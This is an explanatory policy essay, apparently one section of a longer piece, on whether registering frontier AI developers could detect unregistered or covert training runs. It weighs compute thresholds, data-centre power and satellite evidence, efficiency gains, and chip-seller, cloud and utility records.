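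The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the names of services that have completed the process. It counted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. One company can have several services on the list.

The number of unfiled services is unknown. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator acted against AI products that had skipped the filing, as well as tools for making fake nude images or for other banned uses. By June it reported action against more than 3,500 products. That is about ten times the number of filed services, but the two figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the 3,500 includes products penalised for other reasons. Many were probably small apps built on someone else's model, some of which needed only a simpler local registration.

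The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore cover secret research no better than New York's do, although other Chinese laws may apply. A public service is easier to police because it has to attract users, who may include officials.

### The federal government without a register

The United States had a federal reporting requirement for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share safety test results. New York later adopted the same computing threshold. The federal rule didn't depend on revenue, so it would have covered the start-up in the table. The government does not seem to have published a list of the companies that reported. President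 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Nobody outside the government and the companies involved knows exactly what developers have agreed to disclose, or which have refused.

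The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them temporarily unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. On July 8 Axios reported that officials had approved a wider release.

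The evidence doesn't quite show that this is a licensing system, since OpenAI described a request and no published rule required it to agree. But OpenAI had just seen its competitor lose access to the market, so it had good reason to agree. Its conduct is therefore poor evidence of how many developers would volunteer information if they expected no consequences.

The export controls are also relevant to the fear that a register leads to confiscation. The government restricted Anthropic's models without a register, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Staying off a register may make a gun owner harder to find, but it would not have hidden Anthropic, which had already announced its model publicly.

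## Which AI developers could stay unseen without registering?

A company that trains one of the largest models needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city, so officials could probably find it even if it never registered. Smaller developers are harder to spot, and each year they can train models that previously required a large company's resources. A registration law may not apply to a foreign government's project, even if officials can see the site in satellite images.

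### A rifle, a training run and a trained model

An AI developer least resembles a gun owner while it is training a model. The table compares a rifle with a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which New York's law starts to apply, and with the model the run produces.

| | Rifle | Training run | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One of about 857 million civilian guns | Probably few enough to list | As many copies as people make |
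| Size | Fits in a cupboard | Fills a large building with chips | A set of files |
| Supply chain | Many makers, dealers and private sellers | A few chip designers and cloud companies | Anyone who has a copy |
| Power use | None | About 40 megawatts | Far less, for a single copy |
| Staff | One owner | Engineers, managers and contractors | Possibly one person |
| Lifespan | Decades | About 100 days | Indefinite |

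Officials have their best chance of noticing a developer during the training run, because only files remain afterward. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before deployment, which may come months after the run ends.

### The scale of a large run

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies bought in 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. That is about a fifth of the theoretical 8-bit peak given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this research group tracks AI data centres. Over 100 days, one chip performs

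4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400 × 100 = 3.46 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.46 × 10<sup>21</sup>) = about 29,000 chips

The chips draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $1.2 billion for one of this size. A developer that rents the chips pays much less, but then the owner of the chips knows about the developer.

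Newer hardware changes the number of chips a run needs more than the power it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together have as much computing capacity as 2 million H100s. Each TPU has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, so the same run needs about 11,600 TPUs.

The best guide to power use is Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that it has computing capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s and that its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the run would draw about 24 megawatts, or 32 with cooling and other overheads at the average rate for the sites Epoch covers. Both calculations assume that newer chips gain as much speed in real training as their specifications suggest.

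A dedicated 32- or 40-megawatt site is hard to mistake for an ordinary office building, but it is small by current industry standards. Colossus 2 could finish the whole run in two days if it were used for nothing else.

### What outsiders can find

Satellite pictures of AI data centres usually show large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put these permits online. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units. For one Google building in Omaha, the estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity stated in a permit. While looking for one of Meta's sites, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites that it hadn't known about.

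According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch's public database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure in September was 44 percent.

The remainder is large compared with a single run. If the 99 sites in the database have as much computing capacity per megawatt as the five largest, they hold the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, and the rest of the world has about 20 million. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take up about a seventh of 1 percent of that remainder for 100 days. Even if the database really covers 79 percent, the other 21 percent could support more than 150 such runs at once. (These are upper estimates, since many of the smaller sites probably have older chips that do less per megawatt.)

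Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. The researchers mainly cover sites that opened in 2024 or later, concentrate on the United States, and start with the biggest sites. However, they say they often miss sites below 100 megawatts, and any site built just for a run of this size would be smaller than that.

Finding a building also doesn't show who is using it. AI companies rent much of their capacity, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements at a particular site are often secret. A satellite picture of Colossus 2 would look the same whether its owner was training one model, renting the chips to 50 customers or answering chatbot questions.

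### The same capability with fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, then related the score to training computation:

C = k log F + b

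C is the capability score, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Their central estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. For C to stay the same while b rises by that much, F has to fall by a factor of

e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> = 5.9

The table starts from 29,000 H100s and shows how many a developer would need in later years to match the same model. It includes a slower rate of twofold a year, the low end of the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

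| Years from now | Chips, if efficiency doubles yearly | Chips, if it improves sixfold yearly | Power, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 14,500 | 4,800 | 6.7 MW |
| 2 | 7,200 | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 3,600 | 130 | 0.2 MW |

The run fits within an ordinary factory's power supply after a year or two at the sixfold rate, but still needs a substantial data centre after three years at the twofold rate.

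The evidence doesn't show which rate is right. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. They found a fivefold yearly improvement for the original Llama models, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1, but they are suspicious of the last result. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, even though it includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

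A small group may also be unable to use the newest methods, since leading companies keep many of them secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computation used in the most intensive training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a group with 800 chips in 2028 would be matching a model that the leaders had overtaken long before.

How reassuring that is depends on the harm. A company whose models are two years behind will struggle to win customers, but a model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen today would be just as helpful in two years, unless defences had improved by then.

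### Anthropic's disclosure

Some frontier models are already below the size used in these calculations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some had used far fewer, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation.

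Training a model with half of New York's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 14,500 H100s and 20 megawatts. A company that trains such a model stays on the state's register if it has trained another above the threshold, which may well be true of Anthropic, since McCandlish said "most". But a rival that trained only such models would not have to file.

McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models, and that because of it the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it thinks it trains models more efficiently.

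A lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but compliance would be harder to check because a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes only 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts. Training computation also predicts capability less well than it used to. Epoch AI reports that the initial stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, whereas developers now also rely heavily on later training in reasoning and on data generated by other models. Rules often don't count some of the computation this takes.

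### What chip sellers, cloud companies and power companies know

A regulator could ask suppliers about their customers instead of waiting for developers to register. Chip sellers know who bought large quantities, and there are so few major sellers that Epoch's data on chip ownership covers only five makers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

Reports of new sales would not cover chips already sold, which are like the rifles people already had at home. Some of those chips will have changed hands since, but sellers' invoices would at least identify the first buyers. The number of chips already sold is also growing fast. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter could support about 69 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once.

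Chips fail or become too expensive to run within years, so an unrecorded stock of them should shrink faster than one of guns. But unlike old guns, the surviving chips become more useful as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, 4,800 H100s can train a model that would have needed 28,800 a year earlier.

Cloud companies can see more than chip sellers can, because they know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Reports from these five companies would cover most of that capacity, though Google and Meta, for example, would partly be reporting on themselves.

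*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that providers can verify how much computation a developer used without revealing its trade secrets. Under the register that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would report the amount of computation and general information about the hardware, which officials could compare with the provider's records. If a developer declared 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations but its provider had rented it 29,000 H100s for 100 days, the developer would need to explain the gap. The explanation could be innocent, since developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers.

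A power company knows where a customer is using a lot of electricity and when that use began, but not what the customer is computing. Its records would help most in finding training runs that draw tens of megawatts. A developer whose training run draws 1 megawatt would be one of a great many commercial customers using that much power.

All these records would turn up many companies that have no reason to register. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers name 100 customers with enough chips for a large run, and that 10 are registered developers, two are unregistered developers and 88 do other work. Officials would have to investigate 90 customers to find the two. If better methods led officials to ask about anyone with a sixth as many chips, the list might grow to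 600 names, and most of the additions would be irrelevant. Officials could still manage to telephone 90 companies, unlike the tens of thousands of unregistered owners in the earlier gun example.

A law could also require developers to register when they buy a large amount of chips or cloud time, as New Zealand requires gun owners to do when they buy ammunition. The supplier would then have to notice the customer before the training run began.

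### Well-known companies

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that spends on this scale can't hide its existence, and registering it mainly gives officials the names of its legal owners, a contact and an agreed set of duties.

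Developers that outsiders know about can still keep their models out of sight. Outsiders could see Anthropic's growth, its products and some of the data centres it uses, but still overestimated how much computation its models took. Officials who want to know about an unreleased model need the developer's test results and some independent way to check them. Supplier reports would help officials estimate the computation, but not find out whether the model can, for instance, break into computer systems.

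Companies have started to volunteer some information. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Loss tracks progress without relying on the number of operations, which is useful when efficiency is improving quickly. But it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

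### Small and foreign firms

Officials could learn the most from a register about firms they had never heard of. A start-up with a few thousand chips might train a capable model without attracting much attention. Like the fertilizer plant in Texas, it would be easy to find once somebody compared the right lists. Cloud records are probably the most useful of these lists, because a small firm is more likely to rent chips than to build a data centre.

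Current thresholds exempt most such firms by design. *Training Compute Thresholds* counts this as an advantage, since computation is expensive and a high threshold puts the burden on developers with the most resources. As methods improve, legislators can leave the threshold alone and miss a growing number of capable models, or lower it and require filings from more small firms. Guha and colleagues list evasion, the volume of registrations and coordination between agencies as significant problems for registering AI, and lowering the threshold would probably worsen all of them.

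American regulators can put pressure on a foreign firm that rents chips from an American cloud company, and European regulators can do the same to one that sells to European customers. Both may lack influence over a firm that uses domestic chips and serves only its own country, though researchers can still find its data centre. Epoch AI, for example, has measured Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. On the current estimate for Colossus 2, that is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. Even with this information, an American regulator might have no way to make the operator register.

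### Concealed groups and state projects

Concealed groups will not register voluntarily, and government projects may not have to. New York's law exempts government laboratories, and no country can make another join its register. Officials can penalise a private group for not registering, but only once supplier records, informants or ordinary police work have led them to it. To find a foreign government's project, they would need intelligence, chip export records or an agreement that lets each side inspect the other's data centres.

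Nobody appears to have published a count of covert AI projects, so the argument about them depends mostly on how much computation a dangerous model requires. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One of these, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less computation than the plan's drafters thought, some of those clusters are too small to be monitored. A second user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

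Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Matching it would then take 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, which few covert groups could assemble. But the real figure is secret, and Anthropic had just said that outsiders' guesses tended to be too high. If Fable 5.0 actually took a third as much, a group with the new methods would need fewer than 10,000 chips.

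Some dangerous models need far less computation than this. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment by Urbina and colleagues, whose drug-discovery model took under six hours on an in-house server to generate 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity. That model would fall below any plausible computing threshold for registration. Designing a molecule is only one step towards making a weapon, though, and controls on laboratories and raw materials apply to the later steps.

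People can also fear small groups more than the evidence warrants. In 2010 many Americans worried that amateur biologists would create new pathogens at home. As Guha and colleagues recount, a later Wilson Center study found that most of these amateurs were still learning the basics, and that their open culture made it very unlikely that anyone malicious could work among them unnoticed. AI may be different, because a group that obtains a finished model doesn't need the skills used to train it.
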